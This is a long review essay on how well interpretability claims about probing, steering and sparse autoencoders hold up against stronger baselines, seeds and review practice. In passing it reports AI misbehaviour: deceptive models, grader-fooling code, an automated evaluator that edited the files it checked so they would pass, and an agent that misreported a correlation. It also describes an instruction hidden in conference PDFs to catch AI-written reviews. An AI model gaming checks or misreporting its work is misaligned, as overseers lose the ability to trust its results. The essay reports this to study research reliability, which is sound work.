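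| Comparison | Share of datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|
| Both probes read the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe reads all tokens, ordinary probe reads the last | 19.6% |
| Both may read all tokens | 8.7% |

In the middle row, the SAE probe uses more text than the ordinary probe. The comparison in the last row is fairer because the ordinary probe can learn which tokens to weight, and more than half of the SAE probe's wins disappear. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. With either total, there are so few wins that a few datasets could change the percentages noticeably.

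SAEs did find problems in the data. In a task that involved telling human text from AI text, the most useful SAE feature responded mainly to punctuation, which helped because the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. Once the researchers knew to look, they found the same problem using ordinary logistic regression. In a grammar dataset, one feature did better than the ordinary probe on sentences with wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

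Later studies haven't changed the overall result much. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a positive result from Gallifant and colleagues, who compared SAE classifiers only with last-token probes. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced SAEs that beat older ones on a standard benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. If partly random SAEs do nearly as well, a probe's success with SAE features is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's real concepts.

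### Can activation-reading tools explain what a model does?

Probing tests usually have a known label, such as "true" or "grammatical". In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on a more open-ended job, explaining odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects the test cases automatically:

1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each prompt.
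2. Another model looks through the responses for anything unexpected, such as a strange coding mistake.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a Gemma model kept making an error in a function that generates random numbers. The proposed cause was misleading parameter names, so renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The system makes this edit, so predictions can be compared with a measured result.

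The researchers then gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). All three had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour.

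Here, predictors with any of the tools did no better than predictors that only read the transcript, across two target models and three families of predictor. The tools sometimes provided a useful clue. In the random-number case, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model expected a whole number between the two limits, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the tools' output left out the important information or misled the predictor.

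Karvonen and colleagues report that the tools usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, both of which a reader can already see in the transcript, but almost never described the connection between them. The gap between information that is present and information that a model uses also appears in tools that answer in sentences.

Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports, and the researchers, some of whom work there, still defend this. They argue that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, while safety reports cover behaviours like writing code to fool a grader, which may show up more clearly in the activations. The reports also often describe what a model believed, not what would change its behaviour. But the researchers admit that a statement such as "the model thought it had permission" is only reassuring if it implies that the model would otherwise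 have stopped. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and separating what the tools revealed from what was already in the transcript.

### When losing to prompting doesn't matter

Prompting and transcript reading depend on the model's cooperation, a weakness that none of these benchmarks tests. A model in AxBench has no reason to resist a request to mention a bridge, but a deceptive model may ignore an instruction to be honest, and its transcript may show no sign of deception.

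There is some evidence that activations help in such cases. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe did much better than the judge that Cooney and colleagues used. But the judge wasn't given the system prompt that encouraged the model to lie, and the activations can carry traces of that prompt, so the probe may have done better partly because it had more information. Lies that come from training would be a fairer test, because they involve no such prompt. On those the judge did better, though with newer models that wrote out their reasoning.

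The other defence is that some methods are for understanding a model rather than controlling it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage, which makes it a poor choice for a product, but they find it useful for checking labels. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes the model talk about baseball, the label probably isn't an accident of the dataset. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a supervised probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, whereas SAEs can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. The punctuation problem in the AI-text dataset is a small example of this.

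Even so, successful steering doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an activation has two numbers. The first tracks a concept, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the answer but is normally 0. One run has the activation (1, 0) and another has (−1, 0). Replacing the second run's component along the direction (1, 1) with the first run's changes the second activation to (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is now 1. The experiment seems to show that the model uses the concept to produce its answer, although it never does in normal use.

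Research that aims to understand a model needs its own baselines. An explanation should fail on a random network, and it should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than the transcript alone does. CHIVE's tools haven't yet passed the prediction test on naturally occurring behaviour.

### Which claims survive?

Claims that a model's activations contain certain information, or that a steering vector has some effect, have generally held up better against stronger baselines than claims that a new method is the best way to use that information or vector.

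| Claim | Stronger baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can separate true simple facts from false ones | A model with random weights | Survives, with AUROC of 1.0 against at most 0.58 |
| CAA changes average behaviour on multiple-choice questions | Random vectors of the same length | Survives |
| CCS finds correct answers on easy datasets | Untrained probes | Survives, by less than a comparison with guessing suggests |
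| The CCS loss adds much to contrast pairs | The first principal component | Mostly fails at the answer token (71.2% against 69.2%), but holds at the full stop on some datasets |
| SAE features can steer a model | Features with better labels | Survives for selected features |
| Steering vectors and SAE features can replace prompting | A well-written prompt | Fails on cooperative models |
| SAE probes beat ordinary probes | Ordinary probes that read all the tokens | Fails on most datasets |

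## Do papers report enough to check them, including variation across seeds?

To rerun an experiment or add a baseline to it, a researcher needs to know exactly what the original team did. Papers on probing and steering can leave out choices that change the result, and their error bars may cover only one of several kinds of variation. Audits from 2026 found such gaps in neighbouring areas of interpretability research, but none covers probing and steering papers as a class.

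### How much can an unreported choice matter?

The same steering method can work perfectly at one layer and fail at another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built a refusal direction for each of 11 chat models released in 2024. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. They added the direction at three depths and five strengths, and counted how often the model refused harmless requests. The table gives the highest percentage refused at each depth for four of the models.

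| Model | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who steered Qwen2.5-72B halfway through its layers would see no effect and might report a failed replication. The result also depends on steering strength. Averaged over ten models, the refusal rate was 2% without steering, 27% at a strength of 0.2 and 88% at 0.8. At 1.2 it fell to 74%, as the replies began to break down.

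Layer isn't always the most important choice. For the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the wording of the training prompts mattered far more.

The choice of token for testing an SAE feature is easy to overlook. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers often delete its contribution at one token and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A feature can be active at hundreds of tokens, and researchers conventionally use the one where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. Noël matched similar features across six public SAEs for the same Gemma model. For any two of the SAEs, only 30% to 48% of the matched features were most active at the same token, so a comparison between them would mostly measure the features at different tokens.

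Noël tested how much the choice of tokens matters by training six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice each time. When each SAE was measured on its own preferred tokens, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects appeared to come from particular features having different effects in different SAEs. When all six were measured on the same tokens, this fell to about zero. In a second, smaller model it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. Variation between tokens within the same feature was much larger, at 67.4% of the variance.

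Normalizing the effects also reversed a conclusion. Noël asked whether deleting the rarely active features of a trained SAE has larger effects than deleting comparable features of a partly random one. The ratio of trained to partly random effects was 0.68 using the raw effects, so the trained features seemed to matter less, but it was 1.69 after dividing each effect by the size of the deletion. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same features.

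Following a published description doesn't guarantee the same numbers either. Noël reimplemented another paper's detector for features that respond to a single token and, for unexplained reasons, found only 41% to 44% as many such features as that paper had reported.

### What does a new seed change?

"We used five seeds" can describe quite different experiments, because a seed can control the starting weights, the choice of examples or both.

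| What varies | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Starting weights of the probe or SAE | Train again on the same data |
| Examples | Draw new ones, or resample the old ones |
| Layer, token and strength | Repeat the experiment at other settings |
| The trained model | Use other models, or train the same one again |

**Starting weights** hardly matter for the two most common kinds of probe. A mean-difference direction has none. Logistic regression does, but its loss normally has a single lowest point. Suppose each activation is a single number x, and that training adds the usual penalty λw² to discourage large weights. The second derivative of the loss is then

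average of p(1 − p)x² + 2λ

where p is the predicted probability. The first term can't be negative and the second is positive, so the loss curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, and training ends up at the bottom from any starting point. The same is true with thousands of numbers. An exception can arise without the penalty when there are fewer examples than numbers in an activation. Standard training then never changes the part of w at right angles to all the training activations, so anything a random start put there stays. Starting from zero avoids this.

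Other methods have training losses with many minima, so CCS probes trained on the same activations could find different features. The features an SAE learns also depend on its starting weights. Noël cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

**Examples** matter for every method, including mean differences. Suppose the true difference between the two averages has length 10. Suppose also that each of the 4,000 numbers in an activation varies independently within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. With n examples per class, the error in the estimated difference has a squared length of about 4,000 × 2/n. Two directions computed from separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

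100 / (100 + 8,000/n)

| Examples per class | Cosine between two directions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 |

Braun and colleagues found that real steering vectors can stabilize with fewer examples. This is probably because the two halves of a contrast pair share most of their text, so much of the noise cancels out. But rerunning a mean-difference experiment with ten seeds and the same examples would give an error bar of zero, which would not measure how the direction depends on the data.

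Armstrong and colleagues' seeds do change the examples. Their main experiment, from November 2026, tests whether a direction found in one model also works in another. They run both models on the same prompts and fit a linear map from one set of activations to the other. Then they pass the first model's refusal direction through the map and steer the second model with the result. They report

recovery = (effect of the carried direction) / (effect of the second model's own direction)

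where both effects are changes from no steering. Each of the five seeds redraws the prompts that define the direction and those used to fit the map, while the test prompts stay the same.

Fitting the map on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%, and fitting it on school maths problems alone gave 2%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions raised the average to 102%. In this setting, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%, but the worst recovered 44%. The result is therefore fairly stable across samples of prompts, though a single run could still fall well below the average. The kind of prompt affected recovery much more than the particular sample of prompts did.

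The trained model is also a source of variation, since each language model comes from a single training run. Retraining a large model to see whether the same direction reappears is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually test several models instead. Armstrong and colleagues had 100 pairs of models for refusal, all drawn from the same 11 models, so one model that is hard to steer lowers the result for ten pairs at once. They therefore resampled models instead of pairs, which made their confidence intervals two to three times wider. The interval for the 54% average runs from 37% to 70%.

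The same problem affects model organisms. If a probe detects a secret in a single organism, the result may depend on a quirk of that training run. Retraining the organism with new seeds would test this, and it takes far less compute than retraining a large model from scratch.

A result that is consistent across seeds can also vary in other ways that running more seeds would not reveal. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues used a small SAE to split steering vectors into simpler parts. They acknowledge that the parts depend on the SAE's starting weights, the data sample and the number of features, but describe the concepts they found as "broadly consistent across seeds". Their results were much less consistent across layers. Removing a part that represented refusal from a vector for "unsafe" replies raised the score for complying with harmful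 requests from 0.057 to 0.352 halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.020 to 0.046 three-quarters of the way through.

### Circuits and feature labels vary more

Results from circuit discovery, a related method, suggest how large the variation can be. Circuit discovery looks for the connections inside a model that do a particular job. It scores each connection by how much the output changes when the researcher replaces the signal passing through it, averages the scores over many inputs and keeps the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026; first posted in October 2025) tests how much the resulting circuits change, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models on three simple language tasks.

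They resampled each dataset 100 times and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. The index averaged 0.561, which means two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. It was 0.790 with new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 with reworded prompts. Resampling may give a lower figure because each resampled dataset repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the originals.

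Changing the settings had a bigger effect. When the Llama chat model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the full model's answers about equally often, 19% and 20% of the time. If a paper reported only one of these circuits and its error rate, readers would not know that the other existed.

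These numbers probably overstate the problem for steering vectors. Circuit discovery uses a cutoff, so a tiny change in a score can remove a connection from the circuit. Because a mean-difference vector is computed without a cutoff, a small change in the data changes its direction only slightly. Methods that first select the best attention heads or SAE features also use a cutoff, so they may be less stable than mean-difference vectors.

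Automatic labels for SAE features, which researchers use to choose features for steering, are another weak point. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples, and another model scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scores depend on the procedure. For one type of score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples explained 59% of the variance, while the type of SAE explained less than 7%. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, even though average scores were mostly stable. The study used a single scoring model and one layer in each language model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

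### The best of 30 layers

Results can depend heavily on the layer, so researchers often try many layers and report the best. If they choose the layer and report its score using the same test questions, the method looks better than it is.

Suppose a model has 30 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 70% at every layer. With 100 test questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent across layers and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 30 scores will on average be about 2.04 standard errors above 70%. That layer will score about 79%, even though it is no better than the others.

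Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds an update to the same running total. If the probe gets a question wrong at layer 15, it will often get it wrong at layer 16 too. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the bias is √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, times what it would be if the layers were independent.

| Test questions | Upward bias, independent layers | Upward bias, correlated layers |
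|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 400 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |

The bias is smaller if a few layers really are much better than the rest, because fewer layers then have a realistic chance of scoring highest. It grows if the researcher also searches over tokens, steering strengths and seeds.

The solution is to choose the settings on one set of questions and report the score on another. Natarajan and colleagues' targeted deception probes lost most of their advantage when the team chose a probe in advance using separate examples. Hiramatsu and colleagues chose among candidate refusal directions using 20% of the benchmark's prompts and reported scores on the other 80%. Readers can judge the bias only if a paper reports how many settings the researchers tried and which data they used to choose among them.

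Readers also need to know about decisions made after seeing the results. Armstrong and colleagues dropped Gemma-2-27B from one test after their main run because deleting its refusal direction made every reply repetitive. They disclosed this and reported the results with and without the model. In one condition, recovery was 75% with it and 82% without it.

### What have audits of published papers found?

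In *Position*, a May 2026 audit of causal claims, Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions that link an experiment to a causal claim. For example, anyone who concludes from a deletion experiment that a model doesn't use some information is assuming that the deletion removed every copy of it. A high score on some other measure, such as probe accuracy, doesn't test that assumption.

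They started with ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods. One person coded all ten and also searched the main text. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and another three did so in part.

Two people then coded 30 papers independently. They found no dedicated section in any of them, and counted between 19 and 26 papers that used a performance measure in this way. The range depends on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders, which were common. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed in 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

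kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their kappa was 0.26, which implies that chance would have produced about 42% agreement. When another person recoded the papers, kappa against the earlier codes was only 0.08.

A more serious problem is that the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. You can't tell from an abstract whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the count of zero out of 30 is almost uninformative about the full papers. The count of 19 to 26 also describes only the abstracts, and the full texts might state the missing assumptions. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, but Lin and Liu chose those papers by hand and don't present them as representative.

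In August 2026, Noël audited five papers that measure the effect of deleting a single SAE feature. Noël concludes that none report which token they measured at, although the audit's own table credits one of them, Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, with using "one curated token". Four also don't state whether they adjusted for the size of the deletion. The audit covers only what the papers report in the sections Noël reviewed, so the researchers may have applied some of these controls without mentioning them.

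Noël had made the same omission in an earlier draft, which used the usual token without reporting it and concluded that a feature's causal importance isn't a property of the feature. That conclusion did not hold once every SAE used the same tokens. In another analysis, Noël had compared two dataset sizes using files that shared only 7 of 240 features, so the apparent effect of dataset size was partly a difference between features. Noël corrected both mistakes and described them in the paper.

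### What do automated checks evaluate?

AI agents can now run a paper's code and look for problems. In February 2026, *The Story is Not the Science* used one such system, MechEvalAgent, to evaluate 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were code repositories written by people. AI agents had produced the other 20, of which 10 were attempts to repeat published work and 10 were answers to open questions. More than 90% of the 30 failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the claims fit the evidence. Because most of the sample was produced by AI agents, the 90% is not an estimate of how many published papers fail.

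The pass rule was also strict, because the system checked each item three times and the item had to pass every time. Suppose the system wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, independently on each run. That item then has a 14% chance of failing overall, and a flawless project with five such items has a 54% chance of at least one failure.

Human judges agreed with the system on more than 80% of checks. The system found 67 of the 87 problems the judges had found, plus 51 they had missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had one judge, so a comparison with outside judges would be more convincing. Agreement dropped to about 45% when the system could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report.

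Some of the problems would stop anyone from repeating the work. One human-written repository, for a paper on removing knowledge from models, lacked the code for training its probes and for its tests against attacks, although the paper reported results for both. In another project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In early runs, the evaluator itself sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

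In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, set AI systems a harder task. For each of 16 recent interpretability papers, the systems received only the main claim and had to design and run their own experiment without seeing the paper or its code. Human experts then scored the work of Wang and colleagues' own system as follows:

| What the experts rated | Score (%) |
|---|---|
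| Use of data | 87.2 |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3 |
| Carrying it out | 92.2 |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5 |

These scores were about 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code, a general coding agent. They measure how well the system did the research and don't mean that 80% or 90% of the claims replicated. An experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system plausibly explained the difference. The test shows that AI systems can attempt independent replications, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 claims held up.

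### What do conference checklists leave unchecked?

Leading machine-learning conferences ask authors to submit a checklist with each paper. According to *The Story is Not the Science*, these checklists cover statistical significance and whether others can reproduce the main results. NeurIPS, for example, asks authors how they chose their settings and what their error bars capture, but lets them answer "no" if they give a reason.

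Conference checklists ask about statistical tests, yet missing tests were the most common consistency problem that MechEvalAgent found. Nobody has to verify the checklist answers by running the code. A full check took a person 2.2 hours on average in the MechEvalAgent study, and often more than three hours for human-written repositories. At the average rate, checking the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would take about 47,000 hours.

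A general checklist also can't remind authors of a choice they don't recognise as one. As Noël says of the measurement token, it didn't look like a choice. Several of these researchers have therefore proposed rules for their own methods:

- Lin and Liu want conferences to require a numbered list of causal assumptions, with a test or a possible counterexample for each.
- Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above the 0.561 they measured.
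- van der Ben and colleagues ask for the text source, how the examples were selected, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability.
- Noël asks for the token position, the number of positions tested, effects adjusted for the size of the deletion and results across several ways of training the SAE.

A similar list for probing and steering would include the layer, token and steering strength, how many of each the authors tried, which data they used to choose among them, and how the results change with the seed. For a detector, it would also need the exact rule for setting the threshold, to help readers catch errors like the one in the Goldowsky-Dill probe.

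## How do preprints and forum posts shape which results are accepted?

Most results on probing and steering first appear as preprints, papers posted online before peer review, and some of the best-known criticism appeared on forums. Publishing this way may let weak results spread while the corrections go unread, but it may also be why critics have found some problems quickly. The histories of CCS, CAA and the Goldowsky-Dill deception probe partly support both views. All three papers also passed peer review at a major conference, so a lack of review can't fully explain their problems.

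### How many papers are there to check?

arXiv, the server where most machine-learning preprints appear, added 136,823 computer science papers in 2025, according to its *Article statistics for 2025*. That is about 375 a day, not counting 15,395 papers that belong mainly to other subjects. The monthly total ranged from 8,432 in January to 13,732 in October. The server's list for machine learning alone, *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026), has 3,460 entries, or about 112 a day. Neither source counts interpretability separately, so these figures can't show how fast research on probing and steering is growing.

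Submissions to two of the three main machine-learning conferences rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. The numbers below come from fact sheets by ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026), except for ICML's 2025 figures, which a user quoted from an official email in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

| Conference | Submissions, 2025 | Submissions, 2026 | Accepted, 2025 | Accepted, 2026 |
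|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 | 19,525 | 3,704 (32%) | 5,357 (27%) |
| ICML | 12,107 | 24,661 | 3,260 (27%) | 6,552 (27%) |

ICML's 2025 figure leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review. The 2026 figure may include them, in which case the table slightly overstates the growth. Submissions to NeurIPS, the third conference, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

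Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, ICLR (2026) reports in a retrospective, and ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision. An acceptance rate that also counts the withdrawn papers is lower, which makes the final decisions look stricter than they were. But some authors probably withdrew because of bad reviews, so the reviews may have filtered out more papers than the 39% rate reflects.

The number of reviewers hasn't kept up with submissions. ICLR had 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but only 18% more reviewers, although it doubled the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions. The NeurIPS chairs say growth makes reviewing noisier because they have to recruit less experienced people, and even experienced reviewers may not know a new topic well. They also saw reviewers raise their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stay silent or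 critical in private. Even so, NeurIPS considers its 2025 decisions consistent with the standards of earlier years. The chairs were giving their impressions of a process they ran, and they didn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

Conferences have started to limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one for new authors. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues explain in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that expert review needs many experts, and that early-career researchers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues are more worried in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* about "thinly sliced contributions", many papers from one person with small variations on one theme. They think generative AI is making this worse.

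### AI-written papers and reviews

At ICML 2026, some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. To check, the organisers hid an instruction in every submission's PDF where a language model would read it but a person wouldn't see it. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contains both almost certainly came from a model.

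*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had promised not to use AI used a model in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at ICML. The conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The true rate of rule-breaking must be higher, because the detection method mostly catches people who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The 1% is also a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some AI help, so the share among reviewers who had promised not to use AI was larger. The paper makes no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews, some of which may have been good.

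The clearest figures on AI-written papers come from a small part of NeurIPS, the 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view. The track required people to write the text themselves. With the help of an AI-detection company, NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) as AI-written and to request evidence of human writing for another 123 (12.7%). It's hard to generalise from this to papers that report experiments, which had different rules and whose text matters less than whether the numbers are right.

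ICLR looked for references to papers that don't exist. Software compared each reference with bibliographic databases and a web search, and at least three people checked every submission it flagged, because it made many mistakes. For example, it flagged references to real papers whose foreign titles had been translated into English. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference, but it doesn't say how many there were. It rejected 779 submissions without a full review, for all reasons combined.

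### Does a larger volume let more errors through?

It depends on whether reviewing gets worse. Suppose 10% of submissions contain a serious error, and reviewers reject 90% of those. The table shows what happens if submissions double, first with equally careful reviewers and then with reviewers who miss a few more errors.

| Submissions | With a serious error | Reviewers reject | Flawed papers accepted | Share of all accepted papers |
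|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 1,200 | 90% | 120 of 3,200 | 3.8% |
| 24,000 | 2,400 | 90% | 240 of 6,400 | 3.8% |
| 24,000 | 2,400 | 85% | 360 of 6,400 | 5.6% |

In the second row, a randomly chosen accepted paper is no more likely to be flawed than before, but there are twice as many flawed papers. If the number of people doing replications stays the same, each error will take longer to find. In the third row, a small decline in reviewing makes accepted papers less reliable.

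Nobody seems to have measured these rates for probing and steering. The growth in submissions, the smaller growth in reviewers and the rule-breaking at ICML have been measured. It is reasonable to guess that they have caused people to believe more wrong results about language models, but no study cited here tests this.

Reviewing can also fail for reasons that have little to do with volume. During ICLR 2026's discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before authors replied, froze the discussions and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. ICLR found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the decisions, but authors and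 reviewers still lost much of the discussion in which they argue about whether a claim holds up.

### How quickly did criticism appear?

| | CCS | CAA | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | December 2022 | December 2023 | February 2025 |
| Conference | ICLR 2023 | ACL 2024 | ICML 2025 |
| Early detailed criticism | March 2023, Roger's forum post | July 2024, paper by Tan and colleagues | November 2025, the Liars' Bench paper |
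| Time from preprint to criticism | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| A later test by other researchers | 2024, Laurito and colleagues | November 2026, Raj | 2026, Cooney and colleagues |

Roger's forum post was the fastest of the three, appearing about nine months before Farquhar and colleagues made the case against CCS in a formal paper at the end of 2023. The forum also had the advantage that Burns replied in the comments, so anyone who finds the post can see which results Burns accepted and which conclusions Burns disputed. A critical paper and the original authors' reply would normally be separate publications, if the authors replied at all.

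Three cases are too few to show that forums are generally faster, and the criticisms needed different amounts of work. Roger could rerun existing code on public models. Liars' Bench first had to collect lies from several models in six settings, which would have taken months wherever it was published.

Emmons used numbers from the original paper to argue that a simpler method does nearly as well as CCS. Reviewers and readers of the preprint had the same numbers, but neither peer review nor open publication immediately corrected how people misread the result.

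The threshold error in the deception probe was harder to catch because it was in the released code, where a reviewer who read only the paper couldn't see it. Cooney and colleagues needed that code to find out why their numbers differed, which counts in favour of openness. But openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a result. Both the paper and the code had been public since 2025, and the correction came only in 2026.

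The line between formal and informal publication is also not always clear. Andreas and colleagues point out that ICLR discusses submissions publicly, lets authors revise their papers during review, and releases even rejected papers with the authors' names. Burns's team, for example, corrected the description of a figure in the conference version of the CCS paper.

### Do later papers take the criticism into account?

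If corrections in blog posts go unread, papers that cite the original result should often fail to mention the criticism. Comparing citation totals can exaggerate how often this happens, because the original has had more time to collect citations. Suppose 100 papers a year cite a result for three years, and a critique appears at the end of the first year. Even if every later paper cites both, the original will have 300 citations and the critique only 200. Someone comparing the totals could wrongly conclude that a third of the papers ignored the critique.

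It would be better to randomly sample papers written after the critique and check whether and how they address it. No such study seems to exist for CCS, CAA or the deception probe. The 2026 papers already discussed are a poor substitute because most of them set out to test these methods, and people who test a method are more likely to know the criticisms of it than people who just use it. Hopkins and colleagues, for instance, chose their training data in response to earlier criticism.

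The paper by Sadiekh and colleagues uses CCS rather than testing it. It cites the critique by Farquhar and colleagues but still treats CCS scores as beliefs. Someone counting citations would conclude that the critique had reached its readers. One paper can't show how common this is, but it suggests that some criticism has little effect even when it is easy to find and cite.

Ideas from forum posts can also influence later research. In 2025, Schouten and Bloem followed Roger's advice on which layer to read and tested Emmons's doubts about the consistency loss. Until then, people who used CCS had to find the posts themselves to learn of the criticism.

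### What does a researcher gain from checking someone else's result?

Researchers usually get less credit for replicating a result than for proposing a new method. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says that novelty, the field's standard measure of merit, doesn't easily reward reproducibility studies, because they introduce no new model or dataset and set no records. If a replication takes as long as an original paper but does less for a career, most people will write the original paper, which could keep errors in circulation however papers are published.

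The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) is an attempt to change this. Joelle Pineau started it in 2018 as an exercise in which people picked a published paper and tried to reproduce it, and some universities built courses around it. The organisers later found that the best entries tested how far a specific claim held, rather than just labelling a paper "reproducible" or "not reproducible". In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, and authors will present the accepted papers at the conference in Sydney in December.

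To enter the new track, a study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A committee then selects from the accepted papers. The track welcomes failures to reproduce a result as much as successes, along with tests on new models and studies of how well a group of papers holds up. A paper like Da Silva and colleagues' test of steering on up to 36 models would fit well. Researchers can also submit to the main conference, since NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites work on the limits of existing methods.

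The track gives replications more prestige but won't make them faster, since authors needed the journal's acceptance by September 30 to present in December. Someone who finds a bug in popular code should still report it publicly the same day and write the paper later.

ICLR's new submission limits could discourage replications. Students, including several teams at Stanford, did much of the early work on reproducing CCS. A student who may submit only one paper to ICLR might well choose a new method over a replication. This is speculation, as the limit applies from 2027, and anyone could still post a preprint or submit elsewhere.

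### Is the field in crisis?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that much of mechanistic interpretability has failed. The field tries to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress the terabytes of weights in a large model into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

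Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from mechanistic interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent" and point to its record. Researchers thought they had found what a neuron in BERT responds to, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla that seemed to do one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority.

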